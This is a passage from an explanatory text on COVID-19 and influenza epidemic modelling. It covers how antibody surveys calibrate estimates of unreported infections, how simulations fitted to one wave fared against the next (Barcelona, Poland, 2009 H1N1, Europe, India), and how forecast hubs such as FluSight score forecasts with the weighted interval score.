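The calculation may exaggerate the problem, because researchers often measure sensitivity in patients with clear symptoms, and the immunoassay may miss more than 10% of mild infections. In that case, some of the 660 were real infections. Either way, the uncertainty about the test is as large as the difference between the two fitted values of α.

### Fading antibodies and missing participants

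Antibodies fade, so a late survey misses some early infections. ISCIII tested the same people in Spain repeatedly. Of those who tested positive in the first round, 7.1% no longer had detectable antibodies three weeks later, and 14.4% had none after six weeks. The three-week loss was 11.0% among people without symptoms and 2.6% among those who had suddenly lost their sense of smell or taste. Some of this apparent fading is probably false positives that did not recur. In November, 7.1% of Spain's population had detectable antibodies, while 9.9% had tested positive in at least one round. A survey that started in November would have missed more than a quarter of the infections that repeated testing found.

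Fading can explain only part of the Balearic figure's fall from 2.3% to 1.4% in six weeks, because a loss of 14.4% would have reduced it only to 2.0%. Chance could easily account for the rest, since about 30 people tested positive in the first round and fewer than 20 in the third.

People who take part in a survey may also differ from those who don't. In the November round, people with an earlier positive result made up 4.9% of those eligible but 6.9% of those tested. Much of this gap arose because people who had never taken part could not have a positive result on record and were also less likely to take part in November. Among those who had attended all three earlier rounds, 79% of people with a positive result returned, compared with 75% overall. ISCIII weighted the results by sex, age and average neighbourhood income, but these weights can't correct for a difference in participation between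 infected and uninfected people who match on all three.

The bias is much larger when researchers test a group because it is easy to reach. In the first round, 10.2% of health workers who treated patients had antibodies, twice the national figure. A modeller who assumed that health workers were typical of the population would have doubled the calibration factor.

### When agreement is not independent evidence

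O'Gara, Kasman and colleagues (*Start from the End*, 2025) used 2.4 million agents to simulate the Omicron wave of December 2021 to February 2022 in and around St. Louis, Missouri. In their model, 842,356 people were infected and 225,044 became confirmed cases, or one for every 3.74 infections. They note that this ratio is consistent with other estimates from the time.

This agreement adds little evidence, because O'Gara and colleagues had calibrated the model to match confirmed cases, the share of tests that were positive, and the estimated under-reporting of infections. A model that missed the published ratio would have needed further adjustment. They also set the initial number of infected agents by multiplying recent cases by 5, a value chosen in the calibration. For infections before the Omicron wave, they used a multiplier of 4.5 from earlier research.

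The other two targets contain some independent information. If the number of tests is known, the share that are positive depends on how common infection is and on who gets tested. But O'Gara and colleagues also adjusted how much more likely people with symptoms were to take a test. A high share of positive tests can mean either that many people are infected or that mostly ill people are being tested, so this target alone can't determine the number of infections.

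The model also produced 17% more confirmed cases than the 191,759 reported. Dividing the simulated infections by the reported cases gives a calibration factor of 4.4 instead of 3.74. A stronger test would leave the under-reporting estimates out of the calibration and then compare the total simulated infections with a survey of antibodies that only infection produces.

The Dhaka model comes closer to such a test. Its estimate of about 1.1 million infections by mid-August 2020, or 9% of the city's population, was close to a survey figure that Farheen and colleagues took from a newspaper. They treated this agreement as a second check on the model, separate from the calibration to reported cases. But they had chosen the testing shares by hand, partly from news coverage, so it is hard to know whether the survey figure influenced those choices.

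### Manaus: a high estimate before a second wave

Manaus, a city of about two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, had a severe first wave in April and May 2020. In *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon during a largely unmitigated epidemic*, Buss and colleagues (2021) tested stored samples from blood donors and found detectable antibodies in 44% of those from June. After correcting for infections the test missed and for fading antibodies, they estimated that 66% of the population had been infected by June and 76% by October.

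*Resurgence of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, despite high seroprevalence* (Sabino et al., 2021) reports that COVID-19 hospital admissions in the city rose from 552 in the first 19 days of December to 3,431 in the first 19 days of January, even though an estimated 76% of people had already been infected. With an R0 of 3, an epidemic should shrink once 67% of people are immune. The paper proposes four explanations: the 76% estimate was too high, immunity had waned, a new variant evaded immunity, or a new variant spread more easily.

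A simple calculation shows why the second wave itself can't tell these explanations apart. If a is the share of people previously infected and v is their protection against reinfection, the effective reproduction number is R0 × (1 − a × v). The values below are illustrative and assume normal contacts:

| Assumption | R0 | Previously infected | Protection | Effective reproduction number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
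| The estimate is right and nothing has changed | 3 | 76% | 100% | 0.7 |
| The estimate was too high | 3 | 50% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Immunity has waned, or a variant evades it | 3 | 76% | 70% | 1.4 |
| A variant spreads twice as easily | 6 | 76% | 100% | 1.4 |

The estimate may well have been too high. Blood donors are adults healthy enough to donate, and they may have had more contact with others than the average resident. The October figure also depends heavily on the correction for fading antibodies, because the share of donors with detectable antibodies had been falling since the middle of the year. If antibodies faded more slowly than Buss and colleagues assumed, the correction added too many infections.

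The evidence for a new variant is stronger, because it comes from virus genomes as well as from the epidemic curve. Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil*, showed that the variant later named Gamma spread rapidly through the city around the end of 2020. They estimated that it was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier strains, and that a previous infection gave 54 to 79% as much protection against it as against those strains. Either change could have started a second wave even if 76% of residents had been infected. But the variant's spread doesn't confirm the 76% estimate, because the variant would also have caused a large wave if only half the residents had been infected.

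### Why a factor from one wave does not fit the next

The reporting fraction can change within weeks. Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, estimated it for China before and after the travel restrictions of 23 January 2020. Their model linked 375 cities using data on people's movements. These links provided information that reported cases from a single city don't, because the number of infected travellers reaching other cities depends on all infections at the origin, including unreported ones.

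Before the restrictions, they estimated, 86% of infections went unreported, or about 7 infections per reported case. Unreported infections were about half as contagious as reported ones, but they were so numerous that they caused 79% of the reported cases. Between 24 January and 3 February, 65% of infections were reported, so the calibration factor had fallen to about 1.5. These estimates come from a model fitted to reported cases and movements. They depend on how well the movement data represent travel that January, and on the assumption that the reporting fraction was the same in every city.

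Spain's antibody surveys show a similar fall without relying on a transmission model. By June 2020, 5.2% of the population had antibodies, which means about 2.5 million infections. Spain had confirmed about 250,000 cases, so the calibration factor was about 10. The regional news site Noudiari reported that by December the estimated total was 4.7 million infections and the health ministry had counted just over 1.7 million cases. Subtracting the first wave leaves about 2.2 million infections and 1.45 million cases, or 1.5 infections per reported case. The latest of those cases occurred too late to affect the November survey, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but still far below 10.

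The main reason is that by the autumn laboratories could run far more tests and rapid antigen tests had become available. A modeller who applied the first-wave factor to the second wave's 1.45 million cases would have estimated 14.5 million infections, about 31% of the population instead of 5%. The model would then have predicted that immunity was about to slow the epidemic.

New variants can raise the factor again. The St. Louis estimate for the Omicron wave is about 4 infections per reported case, even though this wave came a year after Spain's second wave and far more tests were available. Part of the reason is that many people now tested themselves at home. O'Gara and colleagues assumed that 60% of antigen tests went unreported and that a third of infections caused no symptoms. Omicron also infected so many people in a few weeks that testing systems could not keep up. But the places and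 methods also differ, so the variant explains only part of the difference between 1.5 and 4.

Age matters most when the estimate comes from deaths. Buss and colleagues calculated an infection fatality ratio of 0.17 to 0.28% in Manaus and 0.46 to 0.72% in São Paulo, and suggested that São Paulo's older population explained the difference. Magalhães and colleagues used São Paulo's ratio of 0.7% everywhere in their model. Applied to Manaus, it would give less than half as many infections as the local ratio. (The Manaus ratio would itself be too low if the estimate of 76% infected was too high.)

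The age of infected people can also shift between waves in the same city. Suppose the disease kills 0.05% of infected people under 65 and 5% of those over 65. If older people make up 20% of infections in the first wave, the overall ratio of deaths to infections is 1.04%. If they shield themselves and make up only 10% in the second, it is 0.55%. The same number of deaths then implies almost twice as many infections in the second wave, even though the risk to an infected person of a given age hasn't changed.

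Modellers can let the reporting fraction vary, as Farheen and colleagues did for Dhaka. But if the fraction can change every week, a model can fit any rise in cases as either better reporting or more transmission. Repeated surveys help to separate the two, and India's SUTRA modelling team has used antibody surveys this way.

### Estimating infections after mass testing

By 2025 and 2026, reported COVID-19 cases had become a poor basis for estimating total infections. Most people who test do so at home and hardly anyone reports the result, so the ratio of infections to reported cases is no longer useful. CDC also stopped publishing national case counts in May 2023.

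CDC's seasonal estimates instead start from hospital patients with a positive laboratory test. The method, long used for influenza, corrects for patients whom hospitals did not test and for tests that missed the virus, then multiplies by the number of illnesses per admission. If a region has 1,000 confirmed admissions, hospitals test 80% of the relevant patients, and the test detects 90% of infections, the corrected number of admissions is 1,000/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 1,390. At 40 illnesses per admission, the total is about 56,000. Infections without symptoms have to be added separately.

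Hospital data are more consistent than data from voluntary tests, but the number of illnesses per admission can be out of date, like the old calibration factor. It usually comes from an earlier period, and it changes with the variant, vaccination and the age of those infected. If the estimate assumes 40 illnesses per admission and the true number is now 80, the estimate is half what it should be.

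Swabbing a random sample avoids this problem because it finds infections whether or not people feel ill. The UK's Office for National Statistics did this on a large scale until March 2023, and British researchers ran a smaller study in the winter of 2023–24. Dividing the share of people testing positive by the average number of days they test positive estimates the share newly infected each day. If 2% are positive at any time and each stays positive for 10 days, about 0.2% are newly infected each day. The method is expensive when infections are rare, since a survey has to test thousands of people to find a few dozen infections.

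Wastewater monitoring costs much less and is a good indicator of whether infections are rising, but converting a virus concentration into a number of infected people requires knowing how much virus an average infection sheds. Researchers estimated that amount when they could still compare wastewater with mass testing or random swabs, but it can change with a new variant or more immunity.

A single antibody survey can no longer count recent infections, because nearly everyone has antibodies from vaccination or an earlier infection. Most COVID-19 vaccines used in Europe and the United States produce antibodies only to the virus's spike protein, so researchers can identify people who have been infected by looking for antibodies to another protein, the nucleocapsid. That still doesn't show when or how often they were infected. To learn that, researchers need at least two blood samples from the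 same person, so they can look for a rise in antibodies between them. Even then they will miss infections that produce only a small rise, which are probably more common in people who have already had the disease several times.

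## Simulations fitted to one wave and compared with the next

A simulation with the wrong number of total infections should get the next wave wrong as well, which makes a second wave a useful test. But modellers compare their simulations with later waves in three different ways, and they often call all of them validation:

| Design | What the modellers had seen when they settled on the model | What a close match shows |
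| --- | --- | --- |
| Refitting: they tune the model to each wave | Both waves | Some choice of parameters produces both waves |
| Held-back test: they fit the model to early data and compare it with later data | Often both waves, but they fitted only the earlier data | The fitted parameters also work later, if nobody revised the model after looking |
| Advance prediction: they publish before the wave peaks | Only the earlier data | The model and its assumptions about the future were good enough on that occasion |

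The information about the later period that went into the simulation also matters. Suppose modellers fit a model to a spring wave, add phone data on how much people travelled in the autumn, and reproduce the autumn wave accurately. This is good evidence that the model converts contacts into infections correctly. But the modellers could not have predicted the autumn wave this way in the spring, because the autumn phone data did not exist yet.

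### Barcelona: one simulation tuned to two waves

In *Stochastic simulation of successive waves of COVID-19 in the province of Barcelona*, Bosman, Esteve and colleagues (2022) simulated all 5.5 million residents of the province from 10 February to 6 December 2020. Census records supplied each person's household, age and occupation. The program divides the day into three eight-hour periods and adds up the virus each person encounters at home, at work or school, and in social life. If that exposure is λ per day, a susceptible person becomes infected during a given period with probability 1 − e^(−λ/3).

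The simulation has 64 parameters. Bosman and colleagues fixed 56 of them in advance from sources other than Barcelona's case counts, and tuned the other eight to the number of people diagnosed. They tried a few widely spaced values and kept whichever came closest to the data:

| Tuned parameters | Number | What they were meant to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale that converts exposure into infection risk | 1 | Growth of the first wave |
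| Day on which lockdown starts | 1 | About 2,000 diagnoses a day at the first peak |
| Chances of diagnosis for two groups without symptoms in the second wave | 2 | Ages of the people diagnosed |
| Extra summer contacts: how many, where, from when and until when | 4 | Share of cases in three parts of the province |

The team chose six of the eight parameters, those describing the summer and autumn, by looking at data from those months. They also entered events as they had happened, using phone data to set how many people worked from home or avoided social activities. In the simulation, testing expanded in late June, and compulsory masks cut transmission outside the home to 35% of its normal level. From late October, the simulation assumed that people aged 13 to 35 wore masks less carefully. The team therefore did not predict any of the changes that separated the second wave from the first.

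Even with all this information, the simulated second wave came about two weeks early. The simulation also missed a summer plateau, when several short local waves overlapped. The team had tuned the lockdown date to match the height of the first peak, so there is no prediction error for that height. For the second peak, they report that the simulation reproduced its main features and the relative sizes of the waves in the three areas, but they give no percentage error.

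Bosman and colleagues conclude that extra contacts in the summer explain the strength of the second wave. In their simulation, one extra contact per person produced the wave, half as many produced no wave, and twice as many made it come too early. But other inputs had similarly large effects. Raising the mobility figures after mid-June by 10% nearly doubled the number of infected people and moved the peak a week earlier. Changing the mask figure from 35% to 30% or 40% changed the number of diagnoses by about half. An error in either input could therefore account for some of the effect the team attributed to summer contacts.

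A refitted model can still help rule out explanations. Under the team's assumptions about masks and mobility, the simulation produced a second wave only when the extra contacts were added, so the version without them was missing something. The simulation also roughly reproduced some patterns without tuning, such as the slower spread of the first wave in the outer, less urban part of the province. This supports its description of where people live and whom they meet.

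### Poland: a forecast assessed after the wave

Niedzielewski, Bartczuk and colleagues (2024) report a harder test in *Forecasting SARS-CoV-2 epidemic dynamic in Poland with the pDyn agent-based model*. Their simulation, pDyn, has about 38 million agents, one for each resident of Poland. They ran it on 28 October 2021, about a month before reported cases peaked in the Delta wave, and later compared the results with data collected after the run.

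The team fitted two parameters to confirmed cases: the infectivity of the virus and the share of people with symptoms who did not isolate. They also adjusted contact rates after each change in restrictions, by trying several values and comparing the simulation with cases from 14 days after the change. They estimated the number of undetected infections partly from antibody surveys. The table compares the forecast with what happened:

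| Daily figure | Predicted peak | Actual peak | Error in height | Error in date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New confirmed cases | 25,770 | 24,120 | +7% | 6 days late |
| Occupied hospital beds | 41,315 | 23,520 | +76% | 2 days late |
| Intensive-care patients | 5,311 | 2,115 | +151% | 7 days late |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 889 | 443 | +101% | 4 days late |
| Excess deaths from all causes | 889 | 845 | +5% | 11 days late |

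The simulation predicted the peak in cases well, but its wave was much too long, lasting 68 days at half its height compared with 45 in reality. Multiplying height by width gives a forecast with about 60% too many reported cases over the whole wave. Niedzielewski and colleagues suggest that people took fewer tests around Christmas, whereas pDyn assumed that a constant share of infections was detected.

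The team explains the hospital errors by saying that pDyn estimates how many people need a bed, and some of those people stayed at home. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because nobody counted the people who needed a bed but didn't get one. For deaths, the team considers excess mortality more reliable than the official count. Using excess mortality almost eliminates the error in height but makes the error in date the largest in the table.

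The forecast period was unusually favourable for prediction. Delta had been in the simulation since May 2021, with an assumed 5,400 imported infections, and the wave subsided without new restrictions. The modellers acknowledge that pDyn cannot predict new variants or changes in contacts, and they had entered earlier ones after they happened. Their comparison stops on 31 December, just before the Omicron wave. The average error in one output, the predicted share of vaccinated people among detected cases, rose from 7 percentage points in November and December to 16 points from January.

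The test is also weaker than the date of the run suggests, because Niedzielewski and colleagues ran the simulation before the peak but chose which scenario to report after it. They had prepared an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, which differed in the assumed number of undetected infections and together formed the prediction interval. The paper presents results only from the pessimistic scenario because it turned out to be more accurate.

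They also compared pDyn with a national antibody survey. In December 2021, 86% of adults in the simulation were vaccinated or recovered, while 81% of adults in the survey had antibodies. By the following spring, the two figures were 93% and 92%. But the simulation did not include Omicron, which infected many Poles that winter. The spring figures therefore probably agree because the simulation's overestimate of immunity before Omicron offset the Omicron infections it left out.

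### The influenza pandemic of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States in April 2009. Towers and Feng (2009), in *Pandemic H1N1 influenza*, used confirmed cases from 24 May to 22 August to predict the autumn wave. They fitted an SIR model with an infectious period of three days and seasonal transmission. With their best-fitting values, the basic reproduction number was

R0(t) = 1.56 + 0.54 × cos(2πt)

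where t is the time in years since 1 January. R0 is then only 1.02 at the start of July, when the epidemic barely grows, but 1.73 in the third week of October. The third fitted parameter was the date of the first infection, which came out as 24 February.

The paper predicted a peak in week 42, which ended on 24 October. Doctors' visits for flu-like illness in the CDC surveillance network peaked in exactly that week, at 7.7% of all visits. The predicted size can be checked in two ways:

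| | Predicted | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak week | 42 (95% interval 39 to 43) | 42 |
| Share of the population who fell ill | About 25% | 20% (14 to 29%) |
| Share of the population infected by the end of 2009 | 63% (57 to 70%) | 21.5% with antibodies by early December |

*Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (2011) is the source of the illness estimate. It extrapolated from confirmed hospital admissions to estimate 60.8 million cases by April 2010. This agrees with Towers and Feng's prediction only because they assumed that up to 60% of infections cause no symptoms. The antibody figure is a more direct check on the number of infections, and it is only a third of what they predicted. Such surveys can be biased by who takes part, but a threefold error would be very large.

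The model seems to have got the date right partly for the wrong reason. In its simulated epidemic, the wave peaked because about 40% of Americans had already caught the virus. With an R0 of 1.73, infections would have kept growing if only about 20% had caught it. Other factors must have helped end the real wave, such as existing immunity among older people, uneven mixing or a lower R0 than the model assumed.

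An error in the estimated size of an epidemic shifts the predicted peak date only a little, as in the earlier example of two cities with different reporting fractions. If an epidemic can infect only a third as many people as a modeller thinks, but grows at the expected rate r, it peaks about ln(3)/r days earlier than predicted, or 11 days earlier when r is 0.1 per day.

The prediction was also made close to the peak. Towers and Feng fitted data that ended two months before it, but their paper appeared on 15 October, only days before the peak week began. By then they had seen case counts up to 26 September. They had a good reason to leave out the last five weeks of these counts, which the laboratories were still revising, but they already knew when they published that the autumn wave had begun.

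An international team had published a forecast in September, using data only up to 18 June. Tizzoni, Bajardi and colleagues (2012) checked it against surveillance data from 48 countries in *Real-time numerical forecast of global epidemic spreading*. The forecast came from GLEAM, a stochastic model that divides the world into 3,362 areas linked by flights and commuting. Because countries missed so many cases, the team fitted the model to the date on which each country found its first case, rather than to case counts. That date depends on the number of infections in Mexico, where the pandemic began, and on the number of travellers.

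In 87% of the countries, the peak came within the range GLEAM had predicted, and elsewhere it was at most two weeks outside. The central predictions were less precise, falling within two weeks of the real peak in half the countries and within four weeks in 95%. Still, most of these countries peaked between October and December, so a forecast based on their usual January to March flu peak would have been months late.

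GLEAM also predicted dates better than sizes. Its estimates of how many people would fall ill were generally higher than those from antibody surveys and several surveillance systems. When Tizzoni and colleagues added immunity among people over 60 and the vaccination campaigns, the simulated number of infections fell but the peak dates hardly changed. Their detailed comparison of sizes used these later versions, with a higher share of asymptomatic infections, so it did not test the forecast they had published in September.

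### Europe's second COVID-19 wave

In the summer of 2020, Cacciapaglia, Cot and Sannino (2020), in *Second wave COVID-19 pandemics in Europe*, predicted when the second wave would peak in 24 countries. They used one equation per country. If α is the natural logarithm of total reported cases per million people, then without travel

dα/dt = γα × (1 − α/a)

where γ sets how fast the wave develops (it is not the recovery rate of the SIR model) and a is the logarithm of its final size. Further terms describe infections arriving from other countries and from "Region-X", which stands for the rest of the world or for local hotspots.

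They took γ and a from each country's first wave, in effect assuming that the second wave would be as fast and as large. Since nobody knew how many infections would arrive from Region-X, they tried five scenarios. In scenario (a), every country received infections from Region-X, and scenarios (b) and (c) cut this inflow by 90% and 99%. Each tenfold cut delayed the peaks by about three weeks. Scenario (d) was like (a) but let γ vary by 15%. In scenario (e), which they considered the most realistic, only the ten countries where cases were already rising by 5 August had a link to Region-X.

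The paper appeared on 23 September with an added note. In the countries that had shown no sign of a second wave by 5 August, it had begun about four weeks earlier than in case (e). Cacciapaglia and colleagues concluded that case (a) fitted better, including its dates for the peaks. But their data ended on 30 August, and the main peaks were still to come. National case counts later showed when they occurred:

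| Country | Predicted peak, case (a) | Predicted peak, case (e) | Actual peak in reported cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | Late July | Late August | Mid-November |
| Switzerland | Early August | End of August | Early November |
| France | Early September | Early October | Early November |
| Italy | Late September | Late October | Mid-November |
| Poland | Early November | January 2021 | Early to mid-November |

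Case (a) predicted the peak well for Poland, but its peaks for the other four countries came at least seven weeks too early. Case (e), rejected in the added note, was closer for all four. A wave can start early and still peak late if it grows slowly, so matching the start did not show which case would predict the peak.

The stated uncertainty was far too small. For France, case (a) predicted a peak in week 36 with a standard deviation of 0.6 weeks, but cases peaked in about week 45. The standard deviation covered only the random choice of travel links, not the possibility that people would behave differently than they had in the spring.

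The paper contained evidence of such a change. To match the ten countries where cases were already rising, Cacciapaglia and colleagues had to reduce γ by 15 to 40% in seven of them. The average reduction across all ten was about 21%, but they kept the first-wave values for the other 14 countries. Judging from how far the peaks moved when they varied γ by 10%, a reduction of about 21% would have moved France's peak in case (e) to about the end of October, close to the real date, but Austria's only to early September.

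The fit to the first wave also poorly predicted the size of the second. For France, the first-wave value of a corresponds to about 145,000 reported cases. By the end of November, the country had reported more than two million. Much of this increase came from wider testing, so the second wave did not necessarily infect more than ten times as many people.

### India: a peak mistaken for the end

Reported cases in India peaked in mid-September 2020 at more than 90,000 a day. In October, a committee appointed by the government announced that the epidemic had passed its peak and could be under control by February 2021 if people kept up their precautions. The announcement relied on the model now known as SUTRA, by Manindra Agrawal, Madhuri Kanitkar and M. Vidyasagar. (This is a different Agrawal from the one who worked on the Bengaluru simulator.)

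SUTRA is a compartmental model that separates detected from undetected infections, and its developers used antibody surveys to help set the ratio between the two. In October 2020, Agrawal estimated that about 30% of Indians had caught the virus, but a national survey around the turn of the year found antibodies in only about a fifth to a quarter. Even 30% would not have prevented another wave, because with an R0 of 2.5 and normal contacts, the effective reproduction number would still have been 1.75.

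The prediction looked right in early February, when India was reporting only about 11,000 cases a day. The next wave, driven largely by the Delta variant, reached more than 400,000 a day in May. The committee's prediction was closer to a scenario projection than to a forecast because it was conditional on continued precautions, which many people had relaxed. Many people nevertheless understood it to mean that the worst was over.

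Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar acknowledged in May 2021 that their April forecast of the new wave had been wrong as well. They explained that a mathematical model can predict the future only while the virus and its transmissibility do not change much. Their parameters had been shifting so fast that each fit was soon out of date. Their later record, as Indian newspapers reported it, fits this explanation:

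| Forecast made | Predicted peak | Actual peak in reported cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early April 2021 | Second half of April, about 100,000 a day | Early May, about 414,000 a day |
| Late April 2021 | 4 to 8 May, about 440,000 a day | Early May, about 414,000 a day |
| Early December 2021 | February 2022, 100,000 to 150,000 a day | About 20 January, 347,000 a day |
| 18 January 2022 | 23 January, under 400,000 a day | About 20 January, 347,000 a day |

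The forecasts made shortly before a peak were good, but those made a month or more ahead were wrong by a factor of two to four. Once growth slows, modellers can estimate the peak from the slowdown. Before that, they need to know how fast the new variant spreads and how people will react.

The published version of SUTRA also has a parameter called reach, the share of the population that the epidemic can currently get to. A wave peaks when it has infected much of the population within reach, and a new wave can start when the reach expands. By changing the reach, the model can fit almost any series of waves. But the team estimates the new reach from the case curve after the reach has changed, so a good fit to past waves is not evidence that the model can predict the next expansion.

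### What carries over from one wave to the next

These cases suggest that some features of an epidemic, such as contact networks, change little between waves. Airline routes and households were much the same in the autumn of 2009 as in the spring. Countries with more air traffic to North America tended to have earlier H1N1 peaks that year, and GLEAM reproduced this relationship. When Tizzoni and colleagues used only part of the airline data, the predictions became much worse.

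Seasonal effects also apply to later waves, but they do not determine exactly when those waves peak. In GLEAM, the transmission rate in the northern hemisphere was highest in mid-January, but most simulated peaks came earlier because most people were still susceptible when the rate began to rise. Seasonal variation did narrow the predictions. The predicted ranges were much wider for cities in central and southern India, where the model had little or no seasonal variation, than for places further north.

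The equations for Europe's second wave did not include seasonal effects. Their predicted peaks ranged from July 2020 to January 2021, whereas real cases in France, Italy, Austria, Switzerland and Poland peaked within about three weeks of each other. Possible reasons for this close timing include colder weather and the tighter restrictions that governments in all five countries introduced in October and early November.

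Remaining susceptibility carries over from one wave to the next if immunity lasts and the virus stays the same. Poland met these conditions reasonably well in the autumn of 2021. India did not in the spring of 2021, and neither did Manaus when the Gamma variant arrived a few months earlier.

Assumptions about behaviour and policy that fitted one wave did not fit the next. In Barcelona, the simulation needed new values for masks, testing, mobility and summer contacts before it produced a second wave of about the right size. In Europe, a growth parameter measured during the spring did not suit the autumn, when people were more careful from the start but governments reacted later.

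*V for vaccines and variants* (Delli Gatti, Reissl and Turco, 2023) adds a new variant by assumption to a simulation of the economy and the epidemic in Lombardy. The variant spreads more easily and makes the vaccine less effective, which produces a series of further waves. Because the modellers chose these properties, the simulation shows what such a variant could do but can't predict whether one will appear.

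Even when susceptibility is known exactly, the next wave could grow slowly or very fast, depending on people's contacts and how easily a new variant spreads. Suppose an antibody survey shows that 80% of people are still susceptible, and R0 was 3 in the first wave with normal contacts. The effective reproduction number at the start of the next wave is then 3 × 0.8 × c × v, where c is the level of contacts compared with normal and v is how easily the new variant spreads compared with the old one. It is 1.4 if contacts are at 60% of normal and there is no new variant, but 3.6 if contacts are normal and a new variant spreads 50% more easily.

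### Which predictions people remember

Successful predictions attract more attention than failed ones, and modellers have more reason to write about their successes. Suppose ten teams each pick a peak week at random from the 17 weeks between September and December. There is a 45% chance that at least one names the right week, and an 86% chance that at least one comes within a week of it. If only the best team publishes, its model will look impressive even though all ten teams were guessing.

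Towers and Feng did much more than guess, but one correctly predicted week can't show how reliable their method was. The usual way to find out would be to apply it, unchanged, to several pandemics, but too few have good data. GLEAM's results are less open to this objection because Tizzoni and colleagues reported the predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded. Still, the 48 countries were not independent tests, because the same virus spread through all of them and an error in its estimated transmissibility would have affected every prediction.

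Selection can also happen within a paper. Niedzielewski and colleagues reported the better of two scenarios. Cacciapaglia and colleagues had published all five of their cases, so readers could see that the team changed its preferred case after new data arrived. The more versions a team prepares, the more likely one is to match the next wave by chance.

Many modellers never make the comparison. Niedzielewski and colleagues cite a review of 126 agent-based models of COVID-19, of which only 17% had been checked against real data. Nobody knows how accurate the others would have been, and their makers may have had less reason to expect good results. A fairer estimate of accuracy requires collecting every team's forecast before the outcome is known and scoring all of them.

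## Influenza and COVID-19 forecasts scored every week

Many teams submit forecasts to a forecast hub by a weekly deadline, all in the same format and for the same quantities. The organisers publish the forecasts with their dates, combine them into an ensemble, and score them all when the real figures arrive. A team can't change a forecast afterwards or leave out a bad one.

Most hubs collect forecasts of hospital admissions, doctors' visits, reported cases or deaths over the next one to four weeks. They don't collect forecasts of total infections because there is no weekly count to score them against. A simulation with the wrong calibration factor can therefore score well, since the reporting fraction has little effect on forecasts a few weeks ahead.

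For each place and week, a team submits a median and a set of prediction intervals. The ensemble forecast is often the median of the teams' values. If five teams predict 420, 450, 480, 500 and 1,100 admissions, the ensemble predicts 480, whereas the mean would be 590. Using the median protects the ensemble from one team's mistake, but it also gives almost no influence to a single team that correctly expects a surge.

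Hubs compare every forecast with a baseline that repeats the last observed value. This baseline is hard to beat when admissions barely change. But if admissions grow by 40% a week, it is 29% too low after one week and 74% too low after four, so almost any model that continues the trend does better.

### The weighted interval score

Most hubs use the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises a forecast for a wrong median, for wide intervals and for outcomes outside the intervals. Lower scores are better. If y is the outcome, m the median and K the number of intervals, then

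WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σₖ (½αₖ × widthₖ + missₖ)] / (K + ½)

Here αₖ is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside interval k, which is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside. US hubs have typically used 11 intervals, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a hospital region ends up with 150 admissions:

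| | Team | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 100 | 90 |
| 50% interval | 80 to 125 | 75 to 105 |
| 95% interval | 50 to 180 | 40 to 140 |
| Half the error of the median | 25 | 30 |
| 50% interval: width penalty + miss | 11.25 + 25 | 7.5 + 45 |
| 95% interval: width penalty + miss | 3.25 + 0 | 2.5 + 10 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 25.8 | 38.0 |

The team's relative WIS is 25.8/38.0, or 0.68. A value below 1 means that the forecast beat the baseline.

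Narrower intervals improve the average score only when the added confidence is justified. Suppose a second team has the same median of 100 but narrower intervals, 95 to 105 and 85 to 115. If there are 100 admissions, it scores 1.3 and the first team scores 5.8. If there are 150, it scores 43.3 and the first team scores 25.8. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrower intervals would give a better average score only if 100 admissions had a probability of at least 80%.

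WIS is measured in the same units as the forecast, here admissions. An average across states therefore depends mostly on large states and busy weeks, unless the organisers use relative scores, rates per person or logarithms. An average over a season can also hide very poor forecasts in a few weeks at the peak, which are often the weeks hospitals care about most.

### FluSight in 2025–26

CDC has run an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. In the 2025–26 season, 34 teams submitted forecasts of hospital admissions from 53 models, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). CDC evaluated the 39 models that had submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts, comparing them with a baseline that repeats last week's number. Twelve models beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, including the FluSight ensemble, which ranked 7th.

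The ensemble ranked higher in earlier seasons, but against fewer models. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) placed it 2nd in the first season and 5th in the second. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, compared with 12 of 18 the next year. A health department can still sensibly choose an ensemble that finishes 7th, because nobody knows before the season which six models will do better.

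National admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the increase in late December and the decrease in mid-January. A hospital manager who planned for the top of the 95% interval would have prepared for too few patients in December and kept extra staff on in January when the wave was already subsiding.

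The season also had a second wave. IZ Summit Partners' *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026) describes influenza A peaking in late December and influenza B in March. FluSight's target combines admissions from both types. A simple model that treats influenza as one virus, with immunity building up during the first wave, has no mechanism for producing the second.

### Germany and the rest of Europe

A year earlier, a German hub had similar trouble predicting the winter peak. Schienle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, evaluated eight models that predicted doctors' consultations for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Most models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. For severe infections, they predicted a peak in late January,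 but it came in mid-February.

A forecast that predicts a downturn too early can still be a reasonable guess, because winter waves do end and a model that has learned from past seasons will tend to predict a peak around the usual date. The forecasts are flat partly because the timing of the peak is uncertain. This uncertainty lowers the peak of a median or mean forecast, just as it lowers the peak of an average of several simulation runs. Such a forecast may give a sensible range for each week's admissions and still be a poor guide to how many beds the worst week will require.

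The German teams also had to deal with revisions, because recent counts rise as late reports come in. They first used nowcasting to estimate what the recent counts would be once reporting was complete, then made forecasts from those estimates. The nowcasts were generally good, but some were too high in early January because the Christmas break had disrupted the usual reporting pattern. A forecast based on such a nowcast starts at the wrong level and possibly with the wrong trend.

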